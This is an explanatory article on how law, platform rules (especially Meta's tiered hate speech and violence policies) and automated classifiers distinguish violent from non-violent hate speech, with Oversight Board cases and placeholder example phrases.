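# Violent and non-violent hate speech in platform rules and automated moderation

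## What separates violent from non-violent hate speech

Hate speech attacks people for a trait such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation. Most large online platforms forbid at least some of it, and many treat attacks that threaten or call for violence differently from those that only insult or degrade. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) contrast "kill all [GROUP]" with "[GROUP] are dishonest" and observe that the two "can have different repercussions". Their paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describes moderation software that OpenAI released in 2022.

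Both sentences condemn a whole group, but they differ in the worst harm that can follow and how quickly it can happen. A reader may act on the first, and a killing can't be undone, so a moderator (the person or program that decides whether a post stays up) has reason to remove it within minutes and perhaps to tell the police. The second does harm more slowly, and people disagree more about how much. It is also harder to distinguish from speech that moderators usually want to leave alone, such as a harsh opinion about a religion or about migration, and a mistaken removal there silences somebody who was arguing about politics. Apart from quotation and fiction, very little speech worth keeping looks like "kill all [GROUP]". Markov and colleagues also had a practical reason for using finer categories, which they wrote can greatly reduce disagreement among the people who label examples for the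 software.

Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic, which is a trait that a rule shields from attack. Each rule has its own list of these traits. Hate speech is violent if it threatens, calls for, supports or hopes for physical violence against the people it attacks, and non-violent if it degrades, dehumanises or excludes them without calling for violence.

Violent hate speech includes wishes for violence, such as "I hope someone shoots every [GROUP]", as well as threats and orders. "Non-violent" describes what the words advocate, not how much harm they do. Dehumanising speech, which likens people to animals, disease or other things less than human, counts as non-violent when it doesn't call for violence, even though some of it is far uglier than a clumsy threat.

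### Two questions at once

A moderator who applies these definitions has to decide whether a post attacks people for a protected characteristic and whether it threatens, urges or welcomes violence. The two answers are independent, which gives four combinations.

| | Violence threatened, urged or welcomed | No violence threatened, urged or welcomed |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack on a protected group** | "Kill all [GROUP]": violent hate speech | "[GROUP] are dishonest": non-violent hate speech |
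| **No protected group attacked** | "I will kill you": a threat, but not hate speech | "You are dishonest": an insult, but not hate speech |

People often confuse whether a text is violent with whether it is hateful. "I will kill you" is more alarming than "[GROUP] are dishonest", yet only the latter is hate speech, since nothing in the threat ties it to a group. Markov and colleagues would label the threat as violence, though they add that the same words may be unobjectionable in a novel. They also note that neither a negative word nor the name of a group is enough to make a sentence hateful. Both must be present, and even then the writer may be quoting a bigot to rebut him.

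A platform can therefore prohibit violent hate speech both as hate and as a threat. Disputes can be about the target or about the violence. "Somebody should shoot those people" clearly calls for violence, but it is unclear who "those people" are. "[GROUP] should disappear" names its target and leaves doubt about what the speaker wants to happen to them. Identifying the target does not settle whether a post calls for violence.

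Many general definitions of hate speech do not separate violent from non-violent speech. Stamos (2026), in *Hate Speech, Incitement, and Harassment*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, quotes TikTok's definition, which covers speech that would "attack, threaten, dehumanise or degrade" people for their characteristics. This covers the whole top row of the table. Platforms that separate the two kinds usually do so one level below the general definition, as Meta does with its severity tiers and OpenAI with its subcategories.

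### What the law reaches

The distinction is older than social media, and much of it comes from law. Legal systems differ on how much of the top row a state may punish. Cavaliere (2019), in *Digital Platforms and the Rise of Global Regulation of Hate Speech*, compares hate speech rules on four variables: whom the rule protects, what form the speech takes, what harm the rule is meant to prevent, and how likely that harm must be. The United States is at one extreme on nearly all of them.

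The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, with a few exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* (2024) lists exceptions including obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement, fighting words and true threats, but hate speech is not one of them. An American prosecutor can punish a hateful post only if it fits one of these exceptions, and for the most part only violent speech does.

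Incitement is speech that urges others to commit a harmful act. The strict American test for it comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader. According to the extracts in the National Constitution Center's *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, he had told a filmed rally that, if the government went on suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". The films also recorded derogatory phrases about Black people and Jews. The Court ruled that a state may punish advocacy of force only when it is directed "to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to have that effect. Ohio's statute punished advocacy as such, so the Court struck it down. Ohio therefore could not use that law to punish either the vague talk of revenge or the racial abuse.

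Speech can be a true threat even if no audience might act on it. The speaker must mean to communicate a serious intent to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group, which rules out political hyperbole. *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) addressed how much the speaker must know about the effect of the words. According to the U.S. Courts' *Facts and Case Summary*, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages from 2014 to 2016 to a singer he had never met, opening new accounts whenever she blocked him. One message ended with the word "Die." Colorado's courts convicted him after asking only whether a reasonable person would take the messages as threats. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that prosecutors must also prove at least recklessness. Howe's *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute* describes a reckless speaker as one who knows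 that others could regard the words as threatening violence and delivers them anyway. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a purely objective test would deter people from saying harmless things that a listener might misread.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented, arguing that a threat does the same harm whatever its author had in mind. There are good reasons for Kagan's caution when a court can send a man to prison for four and a half years. But platform moderators seldom know what a user was thinking, and the most they can do is close an account. In practice, they use something close to Barrett's test, asking how a reasonable reader who knew the context would take the post.

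Counterman's messages belong in the bottom row of the table because they targeted one woman rather than a group. American law treats that row much like the top one. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that applied to fighting words only when they insulted people or provoked violence on the basis of race, colour, creed, religion or gender. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) explains that government may ban fighting words but may not single some of them out for the ideas they convey. The Court has upheld longer sentences for crimes motivated by bias, but a hateful viewpoint does not turn lawful speech into a crime. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the justices sided 8–1 with picketers who had brought anti-gay messages to a military funeral.

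US law prohibits, roughly, only violent hate speech, and only some of it. "[GROUP] are dishonest" is lawful, and "kill all [GROUP]" often is too. The Future of Free Speech's *Hate Speech and the First Amendment* (2026), an explainer from a free-speech group, contrasts urging a mob to attack a minority right now, which the state may punish, with talk of violence "in some abstract future sense", which it may not. A "kill all [GROUP]" post that addresses nobody in particular and mentions no specific occasion looks much more like the abstract kind. It also doesn't say the speaker plans to act, so it may not count as a true threat.

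The United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) protects freedom of expression in Article 19, but Article 19(3) allows states to restrict it by law where necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals. Article 20(2) requires states to prohibit by law any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". Violence is only one of these three outcomes, so a speech that urges employers never to hire [GROUP] could fall under Article 20(2) even if it doesn't call for violence. The article's list of protected traits is short, however, and doesn't include disability or sexual orientation.

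Article 19(3) still permits states to restrict some hate speech that falls short of incitement. According to UN guidance quoted by the Carter Center, such a restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. Article 4 of the 1965 convention against racial discrimination, which Cavaliere reproduces, goes further and requires states to make it an offence to spread ideas based on racial superiority or hatred, without mentioning any act that might follow. He also cites the legal scholar Eric Heinze, who argues that provisions this broad, read literally, would be incompatible with free expression. To avoid such a conflict, the United States entered a reservation when it ratified the Covenant in 1992, under which Article 20 does not require or authorise any action restricting speech that the US Constitution protects (*US Ratification of International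 Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*).

Since Article 20(2) is so brief, courts needed help in deciding when hateful advocacy is grave enough to be a crime. The Rabat Plan of Action, which came out of a series of United Nations expert workshops and takes its name from the Moroccan capital, offers a test in six parts:

- **Context:** the social and political situation when the speech was made.
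- **Speaker:** the person's standing with the audience.
- **Intent:** negligence and recklessness do not suffice.
- **Content and form:** how provocative and direct the speech was, and in what style.
- **Extent:** how public it was, how far and how often it travelled, and whether the audience had the means to act.
- **Likelihood, including imminence:** whether there was a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in inciting action against the group.

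The third part is stricter on prosecutors than *Counterman*, where recklessness is enough, though Rabat deals with stirring up an audience and *Counterman* with frightening a victim. The Rabat text also divides hateful speech into three categories: speech that deserves criminal punishment, speech that may justify a civil suit or an administrative sanction, and speech that calls for no sanction but still raises concern about tolerance and civility.

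Under a test like this, the words alone settle little. If an anonymous account with ten followers posted "[GROUP] are dishonest", the post would almost certainly stay in the mildest of those classes. A court would have much more to consider if a popular broadcaster repeated the statement every night during ethnic riots, hoping for more riots.

European Union law explicitly covers non-violent hate speech. The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) obliges member states to punish anyone who intentionally and publicly incites "violence or hatred" against a group, or a member of a group, defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. A speaker can therefore commit the offence by inciting hatred without mentioning violence. The maximum sentence must be at least between one and three years in prison.

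It is harder to determine how severe speech must be for the decision to cover it. The decision describes "hatred" only as hatred based on the listed traits, without specifying its intensity. Its preamble limits it to "particularly serious forms" of racism and xenophobia, and member states may choose to punish only conduct that is likely to disturb public order or that is threatening, abusive or insulting. A single statement that "[GROUP] are dishonest" would probably go unpunished in most countries. A campaign to persuade the public that [GROUP] are vermin might well be punished, though it would be lawful in the United States.

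None of these tests directly binds a platform's own rules. The treaties apply to states, and the First Amendment restrains government but generally leaves private companies free to remove what they like. A company based in California can therefore delete speech worldwide that the US government could not punish. Cavaliere compared the terms of use of several large platforms with the legal standards and found that the terms let the companies remove significantly more than the law forbids. Under the EU's voluntary code of conduct of 2016, the companies review complaints against their own rules first and against national law only where necessary.

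### Scores, thresholds and errors

Platforms receive too many posts for people to read them all, so much of the sorting is done by a classifier, a model that gives a text a score or label for each category of content. A classifier that receives only the text of a post has direct access to one of the six Rabat factors, content and form. It might return 0.92 for violent hate speech and 0.30 for an ordinary insult. The score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the value above which the platform removes the post or sends it to a human reviewer.

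Precision and recall measure how well this works. Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the rule, and recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless here because violations are so rare. When Markov and colleagues sampled what users had typed into OpenAI's models, only 0.017% of the prompts contained hateful content with threats. A program that never flagged anything would be right 99.983% of the time but miss every violation.

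Suppose a real classifier runs on the same million prompts, 170 of which are true violations (the rate is OpenAI's, the rest is invented). At a threshold of 0.5, it flags 204 prompts, 102 of them correctly, so precision is 50% and recall is 60%. If the platform raises the threshold to 0.9, the classifier flags only 80 prompts, 68 of them correctly, so precision rises to 85% and recall falls to 40%. The platform then accuses fewer innocent users but misses more threats. Even at 0.5, the classifier wrongly flagged only about one harmless prompt in 9,800, but half of its flags were wrong because violations are so rare that a tiny error rate on harmless prompts produces as many false flags as correct ones.

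A platform can use a different threshold for each kind of hate speech. For violent hate speech, it could set a low threshold, accept the false alarms and have people check them, because a missed call to kill may lead to a death. For non-violent hate speech, it could remove posts automatically only at very high scores, because the more likely mistake is deleting someone's opinion. This works only if the classifier can distinguish the two kinds. If each post gets a single label and the classifier labels "kill all [GROUP]" as merely derogatory, it has detected hate speech but still made two errors, a miss in the violent category and a false alarm in the non-violent one.

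## How platform rules draw the line

A classifier can separate violent from non-violent hate speech only if someone has defined the boundary between them. Meta's boundary is the easiest to trace because the company, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, publishes its rules with a log of edits going back to 2018. For about five years, Meta covered both kinds in one policy. It moved violent hate speech to another policy in December 2023 and stopped prohibiting much of the non-violent kind in January 2025.

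### One policy with three tiers

Facebook first defined an "attack" in its hate speech rule in August 2018, according to The Future of Free Speech (2023). It defined an attack as violent or dehumanising speech, a statement of inferiority, or a call for exclusion or segregation. Facebook sorted these kinds of attack into three tiers by how serious it judged each to be.

The change log for Meta's rule, now called *Hateful Conduct*, preserves the early wording. Tier 1 covered violent speech, dehumanising comparisons (for example, to filth, bacteria or animals) and mockery of hate crimes and their victims. Tier 2 covered claims that a group was physically, mentally or morally deficient, along with expressions of contempt and disgust. Tier 3 covered calls to exclude or segregate people. Facebook also banned slurs but gave them no tier.

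Facebook placed both "Kill all [GROUP]" and "[GROUP] are rats" in Tier 1, so a moderator applying the tiers did not need to distinguish them. The tiers mattered more for migrants, whom Facebook protected only from Tier 1 attacks. Users could not call migrants vermin, but they could demand that the country expel them.

Facebook's definition of violent speech covered more than physical attacks. The oldest wording in the log bans support for "death/disease/harm", and Meta kept that formula in its internal guidance after dropping it from the public text. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, quotes the guidance in *Post in Polish targeting trans people*. The guidance covered calls for death, disease or harm, as well as stated intentions, wishes and conditional statements. Hoping that everyone in [GROUP] would catch a fatal disease therefore counted as violent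 speech.

### The split of December 2023

Meta later removed "violent speech or support" from Tier 1 and added a note referring readers to its Violence and Incitement policy. The log doesn't date its edits, but the Oversight Board dates the move to 6 December 2023. Meta cut the three tiers to two in the same edit, so that change almost certainly has the same date. Meta's published list of revision dates has no entry between May 2023 and February 2024, but the Board's date is more credible because the Board was questioning Meta about this rule at the time.

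The move split the old category of violent speech. Speech about violence that a person would commit went to the other policy. Speech about harm caused by a disease, natural disaster, accident or deity stayed in Tier 1, in a new list that reuses much of the old internal definition. Calls for exclusion moved up to Tier 2, and by 2024 Tier 1 included slurs.

Before the split, Meta grouped posts by target, so threats against [GROUP] were classified with insults against [GROUP]. Since the split, it has grouped threats together, whoever the target is. The change seems to have mostly affected how posts are classified. When the Board asked about a post that Meta had removed as violent hate speech, the company replied that the post would still break its rules after the split. But comparisons of Meta's hate speech figures from before and after December 2023 need to account for which policy the threats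 were counted under.

Meta once classed the borderline phrase "[GROUP] shouldn't exist" as an expression of contempt in Tier 2. It moved the phrase to Tier 1, alongside claims that a group does not exist at all, in the edit that created the two tiers. Thirteen months later, it deleted the ban.

### What Meta dropped in January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta renamed its hate speech policy Hateful Conduct and rewrote much of it. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that Meta would remove restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender that were "out of touch with mainstream discourse" (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). Meta kept the basic definition, a direct attack on people for a protected characteristic, but changed the list of things that count as an attack.

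| Content about a protected group | Before 7 January 2025 | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons to animals, insects, microbes or subhumans | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Comparisons to objects, faeces, filth or diseases such as cancer | Tier 1 | No longer listed, with one exception |
| Calling the group murderers, terrorists or sexual predators | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Calling the group thieves or simply criminals | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
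| Saying that the group does not or should not exist | Tier 1 | No longer listed |
| Slurs, Holocaust denial, Blackface, mockery of hate crime victims | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Hopes for disease, disaster, suicide or accidental death | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| "I hate [GROUP]", "I don't like [GROUP]", or calling oneself a racist | Tier 2 | No longer listed |
| Calling the group mentally ill | Tier 2 | Tier 2, but allowed when based on gender or sexual orientation |
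| Calls for exclusion or segregation | Tier 2 | Tier 2, with new exceptions and no mention of expulsion |
| Claims that the group spreads or caused Covid-19 | Banned, no tier | No longer listed |

The exception in the second row is comparing Black people to farm equipment. Schneider says Meta now allows this comparison, but the current rules still ban it as a harmful stereotype rather than as a comparison to an object. Meta defines harmful stereotypes as dehumanising comparisons that people have historically used to attack, intimidate or exclude particular groups.

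Under the exceptions for exclusion, users may argue for keeping people of one sex or gender out of toilets, sports, support groups and certain schools, and out of military, police and teaching jobs. They may argue for the same job limits based on sexual orientation if their argument is based on religious belief.

Nearly everything Meta dropped from its rules was plainly non-violent. The hardest item to classify is "[GROUP] shouldn't exist", which can be a poorly worded philosophical claim about identity or a wish that the group's members were dead. To remove it under the current rules, a moderator has to interpret it as a hope for death, and the rules include no guidance on when to do so.

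Meta also deleted its explanation of why it bans hate speech. Fortune (2025) reported that the old rationale connected even the non-violent categories to violence, saying that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may in some cases promote offline violence. Schneider writes that every mention of offline violence disappeared, but one remains in the current definition of harmful stereotypes, which Meta says are often linked with such violence. Meta therefore still gives violence as a reason for banning Blackface, but no longer for banning insults.

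The public text does not settle every case. Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) reported that users could now call ethnic groups "filth", which follows from the deletion of that comparison. Yet Tier 2 still forbids insults about "dirtiness", so a careful reader could conclude that the insult is allowed or that it is banned. Examples in The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) show how Meta wanted the rules read. Users could call immigrants of a named nationality trash, say that one race is more violent than another, or declare pride in being a racist. The last follows directly from the deletion of the line on admitting to intolerance. The first is harder to explain, since nationality is a protected characteristic and Tier 2 bans allegations of worthlessness. Presumably Meta treated the post as an attack on immigrants, who have no protection in Tier 2.

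Another change appears only in the guidance Meta gives its reviewers, so users can't learn about it from the published rule. The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) explains that Meta used to forbid users to say either that a group "are killers" or that they "kill". Since 7 January 2025 it has allowed the second, because it describes behaviour rather than what people are. "[GROUP] are murderers" still breaks Tier 1, while "[GROUP] murder people" does not, even when it refers to the whole group. It's hard to see why a frightened or angry neighbour would react differently to the two sentences.

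According to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*, Meta also announced that day that its automated systems would focus on high-severity violations and act on lesser ones only after someone reports them.

### Sorting a post today

Under Meta's current rules, a moderator must first decide whether a post attacks people or something people believe in. Meta allows attacks on concepts and institutions, so a user may call a religion stupid but not its followers. Meta makes an exception when an attack on an idea is likely to contribute to imminent harm (physical injury, intimidation or discrimination) to the people linked with it. To judge this, Meta considers factors such as recent violence against the group, tensions raised by an election or conflict, and in some cases whether the speaker is a public figure. These factors closely resemble those in the Rabat test for criminal incitement.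 Meta says it needs extra information to enforce this exception, so a moderator who has only the post can't apply it.

If the target is people, the moderator asks whether the attack is about a protected characteristic. Meta lists race, ethnicity, national origin, caste, religious affiliation, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious disease. Age counts, and occupation gets some protection, when it appears together with another listed trait. Tier 1 also protects refugees, migrants, immigrants and asylum seekers. It doesn't cover subsets that make up less than half of a group, or groups described as having committed violent or sexual crimes. Tier 1 therefore covers "[GROUP] are rats" but not "A few [GROUP] are rats".

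Next comes the violence question. Hateful Conduct covers calls and hopes for "death without a perpetrator or method", and sends "serious or specific threats and calls for violence" to the other policy. Four wishes show where this puts the line:

- "I hope [GROUP] all die" names no killer and no means, so it is hateful conduct.
- "I hope an earthquake buries [GROUP]" is also hateful conduct, because a natural disaster does the killing.
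- "I hope someone shoots every [GROUP]" has both a perpetrator and a method, so it falls under Violence and Incitement.
- "[GROUP] should kill themselves" is hateful conduct, and breaks Meta's separate rule on suicide as well.

This is close to the distinction between violent and non-violent hate speech, since an earthquake is not an act of violence. The two distinctions are hardest to match for "death to [GROUP]". Read literally, the slogan is like a wish for an earthquake because it names no killer, but if a crowd chanted it outside a place of worship, there would be little doubt about who was meant to do the killing. "Kill all [GROUP]" is different because it is addressed to somebody. Meta's phrase "serious or specific" adds to the uncertainty, because a call for violence can have an obvious perpetrator without being serious or specific. Meta would normally remove such a post anyway under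 its Violence and Incitement policy, which covers many threats against protected groups whether or not they are serious.

A post that does not wish harm on a group may still dehumanise or insult it, and Meta uses its tiers to decide whether to forbid the post. Finally, the moderator checks for exceptions. Meta allows users to repeat hateful speech to condemn or report it, and to use slurs about themselves. It allows satire when the offending words mock or criticise somebody else's view. It also allows cursing at a gender after a romantic break-up. Meta may remove a post if the user's intention to condemn hateful speech or reclaim a slur is unclear.

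### How severe, and how credible

Meta's *Violence and incitement* defines a threat as any statement or image that represents an intention, aspiration or call for violence against a target. Hopes and conditional statements count. The policy ranks threats by severity. High-severity threats could lead to death, and mid-severity threats could lead to serious injury. Meta's public text does not define low severity, but it presumably means lesser physical harm, such as a slap.

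For some targets, Meta considers whether a threat is credible as well as how severe it is. A threat is credible, roughly, if there is a real danger that somebody will carry it out.

| Who is threatened | High severity: does Meta remove it? | Mid severity | Low severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People targeted for a protected characteristic | Yes | Yes, credible or not | Yes |
| Children | Yes | Yes, credible or not | Yes |
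| Private adults | Yes | Yes, credible or not | Yes, if the target reports it |
| Adult public figures | Yes | Only if credible | No general protection |
| Groups without a protected characteristic | Yes | Only if credible | No general protection |

Meta applies stricter rules to calls for violence when the target is a group defined by a protected characteristic. It removes calls for serious injury without testing whether they are credible, and it also removes calls for minor injury. Landlords are not such a group, so if a user writes that somebody should break the legs of every landlord in the city, Meta removes the post only if it looks credible, and most such posts are complaints about rent. If the user writes the same thing about every [GROUP], Meta removes the post whether or not he seems to mean it. If the user calls for a slap instead of broken legs, Meta leaves up the post about landlords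 but still removes the one about [GROUP].

There is a decent argument for Meta's rule. A threat's credibility depends on the speaker, but the audience for a joke about breaking the legs of [GROUP] may include people who already want to do it, and members of [GROUP] who have met such people. The rule also spares moderators from guessing about intentions. The drawback is that Meta removes some obvious jokes. The rule resembles the ordinance that the Supreme Court struck down in *R.A.V.*, but a private company is free to adopt it.

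Meta makes some allowance for threats against violent people. It treats "I hope they kill the terrorists" as non-credible without specific evidence to the contrary. It may also tolerate threats made in self-defence or in defence of another person, within narrow limits, but the allowance does not cover threats against people targeted for a protected characteristic.

Coded threats need more work. A coded threat is one whose violent meaning depends on context, such as a reference to a past massacre. Meta removes one only when it finds both a threat signal and a context signal. A threat signal can be:

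- a retaliatory setting, where the speaker wants violence in answer to a real or imagined grievance;
- a reference to historical or fictional violence;
- a threatening call to action;
- a hint that the speaker knows where the target lives, works or travels.

The context signal can be local knowledge confirming that the statement could lead to imminent violence, a report from the target or an authorised representative, or the fact that the target is a child. This works for an individual, who can report a veiled threat and explain what it means. But a whole protected group can't file a report, and the rule does not define who would count as its representative. Unless the post singles out a child or someone who reports it, Meta has to rely on local knowledge. A coded call to massacre [GROUP] can therefore be harder to remove than a veiled threat to one member of it.

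### The same words on other platforms

X, formerly Twitter, also has separate policies for hateful conduct and violent speech. Its *Violent Speech Policy* (2023) bans hoping that others will "die, suffer illnesses, tragic incidents" or other physical harm. "I hope [GROUP] get cancer" is therefore violent speech on X, whereas Meta treats it as hateful conduct. X's policy applies to any target, so the same wish about landlords also breaks it.

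X's violence rule is broader in other ways. It covers coded language that indirectly incites violence and praise for past attacks. The only glorification Meta's violence policy names is of gender-based violence, by which it means partner violence and honour-based violence. Meta deals with praise for mass killers mainly in a separate policy on dangerous organisations, and with mockery of hate crime victims in Tier 1. X allows hyperbole between friends, talk about video games and sport, and satire that expresses a viewpoint without instigating violence. It may suspend an account immediately for a violation, but more often locks the user out temporarily.

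YouTube, TikTok and Reddit each have a hate rule that covers both violent and non-violent hate speech, and a second rule that covers violence against anyone. In the table, Meta's entry reflects its current text, and X's violence rule dates from October 2023. The other entries describe the published rules as they stood in 2024.

| Platform | One rule or two? | Wishes of harm | Dehumanisation |
|---|---|---|---|
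| **Meta** | Two since December 2023 | Violence by a person goes to the violence policy; disease, disaster or death with no perpetrator is hateful conduct | Hateful conduct bans comparisons to animals, insects, microbes and subhumans, but no longer most objects |
| **X** | Two | The violent speech policy bans them for any target, including wishes for illness | The hateful conduct policy bans it |
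| **YouTube** | One hate speech policy for both kinds, plus other policies on threats and incitement | The harassment policy bans wishing death or serious injury on an identifiable person | The hate speech policy bans comparisons to animals, pests or disease |
| **TikTok** | One hate speech rule for both kinds, overlapping with a rule on violence | The violence rule bans expressing a desire to injure a person or group | The hate speech rule bans it |
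| **Reddit** | One rule against inciting violence and promoting hate, overlapping with a rule on violent content | Neither rule names them; Reddit bans content that encourages, glorifies, incites or calls for violence | Reddit treats it as promoting hate, and gives the example of calling a racial minority subhuman |

All five platforms forbid calls to kill a protected group and forbid at least some dehumanising speech. They disagree most about wishes for harm. This matters when comparing platforms or training one classifier on posts from several of them, because "violent" does not mean the same thing in each company's rules. A wish for a fatal accident would be labelled violent under X's policy and non-violent under Meta's. A single hate speech label from YouTube or TikTok would not show whether the post was considered violent.

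### How much non-violent speech should a platform ban?

Few people object to banning calls for murder, but there is disagreement about how much further a platform should go. Part of that disagreement is about harm that many posts cause together but no single post causes. In a case about immigration, a majority of the Oversight Board thought it appropriate for Meta to consider how an accumulation of hateful posts on its platforms affects human rights. In an earlier decision, the Board reasoned that leaving such content to build up during a conflict may make discrimination and violence more likely. A moderator judging each post alone might find it too mild to remove, and a rule that bans only calls to violence would not cover these posts.

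Another argument for broad rules is that hate speech can stop people from speaking. Meta still writes that people use their voice more freely when they don't feel attacked for who they are. A user who receives forty messages a day calling [GROUP] vermin may well stop posting, so the platform loses her speech without having removed anyone's posts. This argument holds whether or not hate speech leads to violence, which makes it more robust than the argument from accumulation. But it would also justify rules against much more than hate speech, because people also leave conversations over rudeness that has nothing to do with a protected characteristic. A platform that relies on this argument therefore needs a further reason to restrict only hate speech.

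The opposing complaint is "scope creep", the phrase The Future of Free Speech used for its study of how platforms have widened their hate speech rules. The group argues that companies have gone well beyond what human rights law requires, both in the speech they forbid and in the traits they protect, and that they should move back towards that standard.

Meta's log contains plenty of evidence for the complaint. The oldest version of Tier 2 gives a few sample words for each kind of insult. By 2024 Meta had separate lists for appearance, intellect, education, mental health, character and sexual behaviour. It also banned saying that males are superior to females, or saying "I don't care for" a protected group. The ban on exclusion was originally a single sentence, but it grew to include definitions of explicit, political, economic and social exclusion. Most of these additions look reasonable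 individually, and some only spelled out what moderators were probably doing already. Together, though, they extended a rule about attacks to cover many expressions of dislike.

Each category added to a rule gives moderators another thing to get wrong, and users can't follow a rule that is too long to read. Precision also tends to fall as a rule extends from violence to mild contempt. In the immigration case, a minority of the Oversight Board found that removal would have been justified only if the posts had incited likely and imminent violence or discrimination. That standard is slightly broader than the American one, which covers incitement to lawless action, and far narrower than any of the rules in the table.

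The Board as a whole has not accepted that standard. In a decision about a slur, it held that Meta may prohibit "some discriminatory expression" even if the expression does not incite violence or discriminatory acts. This seems right at least for dehumanising speech. Very few political arguments depend on claiming that [GROUP] are rats, so the ban does little harm even if its benefits are uncertain. The scope creep critique is much more persuasive about "I don't like [GROUP]". That opinion is unpleasant, but people need to be able to admit to it if anyone is going to argue them out of it.

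Meta's 2025 revision removed that line, so it partly answered the critics. But a platform can narrow its rule by dropping a kind of speech from it for every group or by removing protection from some groups, and Meta did both. It still forbids users to call members of a religion mentally ill but allows them to say it of gay people. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, objected on the day of the change that the platforms had become unsafe for users and advertisers. The Oversight Board called the changes "hastily announced", as Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes company's 'hastily announced' hate speech policy changes* reported, and asked Meta to take the word "transgenderism" out of the rule, but the word is still there. A defender of free speech has as much reason as GLAAD to dislike the exception for mental illness, because a rule that depends on which group is attacked restricts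 speech by viewpoint.

It is harder to establish whether the narrower rule has made the platforms worse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025, according to Hutchinson's *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (2026). Meta denies that its changes increased antisemitic content, as The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports. Even if the fourfold figure is accurate, it can't show that the new wording caused the rise. Meta relaxed its automated enforcement at the same time, which could have increased hateful comments even under the old rule.

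Rules about violence can also widen to cover non-violent speech. In March 2026 Meta added the word "antifa" to its Violence and Incitement policy, according to documents described in The Intercept's *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying “Antifa”* (2026). A post that contains the word may now break the rules if it also contains a "content-level threat signal". One reasonable signal is bringing a weapon to an event. Others include military language, a picture of a weapon, and references to past violence, including historic wars. Read literally, the rule could cover posts that threaten nobody, such as The Intercept's example of a post comparing today's antifascists with those of the Second World War. Even if Meta limited its hate speech rule to explicit violence, it would still have to decide what counts as a sign of violence.

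## Cases that fall near the line

Written rules work well for explicit statements like "kill all [GROUP]". Disputes arise over posts that leave something out, such as who would do the harm, what they would do, or which group the writer means. Many of these disputes have reached the Oversight Board. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post but not its policy recommendations. In a full decision, the Board explains what reviewers first decided, how Meta defended or changed that decision, and where Board members disagreed. If Meta admits a mistake after the Board raises a case, the Board may issue a short summary decision, which sets no precedent.

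The Board chooses its cases, often because something went wrong, so these cases are not a measure of how often Meta judges such posts correctly. They are more useful for finding the detail that determined which side of the line a post fell on.

### Death with no killer

In July 2022 a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, with his beard shaped into a fist around a chained, blindfolded woman. The caption used the phrase "marg bar", literally "death to", against the Islamic government and Khamenei. According to the Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023), a reviewer removed the post as a threat of deadly violence. Meta also stopped the user from creating any content for seven days and from posting in groups for thirty. After the Board took up the case, Meta restored the post as newsworthy, an exception it had made only 68 times in the year to June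 2022, but still maintained that the caption broke its rules.

The Board decided that the caption had never broken the rule. Iranian protesters commonly chant "marg bar" to mean "down with", and during the protests nobody would have taken the cartoon for a credible plan to kill Khamenei. But the Board concluded that no universal rule on the phrase was possible. It wrote that "marg bar Salman Rushdie" is different because the novelist is the subject of a fatwa and people have tried to kill him. "Death to" a politician during the January 6 riot in Washington is also different, because politicians were in danger that day and English speakers don't generally use the phrase as rhetoric.

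None of these sentences names a killer, but Rushdie's enemies could easily find one. The best test of whether a wish with no named agent works as a threat seems to be whether the audience knows who might carry it out. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran's Supreme Leader* accepts that the Iranian slogan alone is unlikely to put anyone in physical danger. Meta adds, reasonably, that it has little ability to know what a user intends.

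The slogan against Khamenei targeted a head of state, so it did not attack a protected group. "Death to [GROUP]" does attack one, and would normally count as hateful conduct under Meta's wording. If mobs are already attacking [GROUP], however, the phrase is closer to the Rushdie example, and under the Board's reasoning it should be treated as a threat.

### Existence and expulsion

In March 2025, a Facebook user commenting on a post about the history of Romani migration wrote that Romani people "should not exist" and were only a problem for the world. Meta left the comment up, and another user appealed. The Oversight Board's *Comment Stating Romani "Should Not Exist"* reports that Meta reversed its decision when the Board asked about the case.

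Meta had deleted its explicit ban on the phrase two months earlier, but it could still remove the comment without reading it as a hope for death. It treated the comment as a call for "general exclusion", a Tier 2 category that it illustrates with "No X allowed!". It told the Board that "no more" and "a world without", followed by the name of a group, also break this rule. Meta therefore still forbids at least some statements it appeared to have allowed, but under a rule where few users would look for the ban.

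The choice of heading matters most for migrants and refugees, whom Tier 2 does not protect. The ban on "shouldn't exist" covered refugees when it was in Tier 1. Now "Refugees should not exist" breaks the rules only if a moderator reads it as a wish for their deaths.

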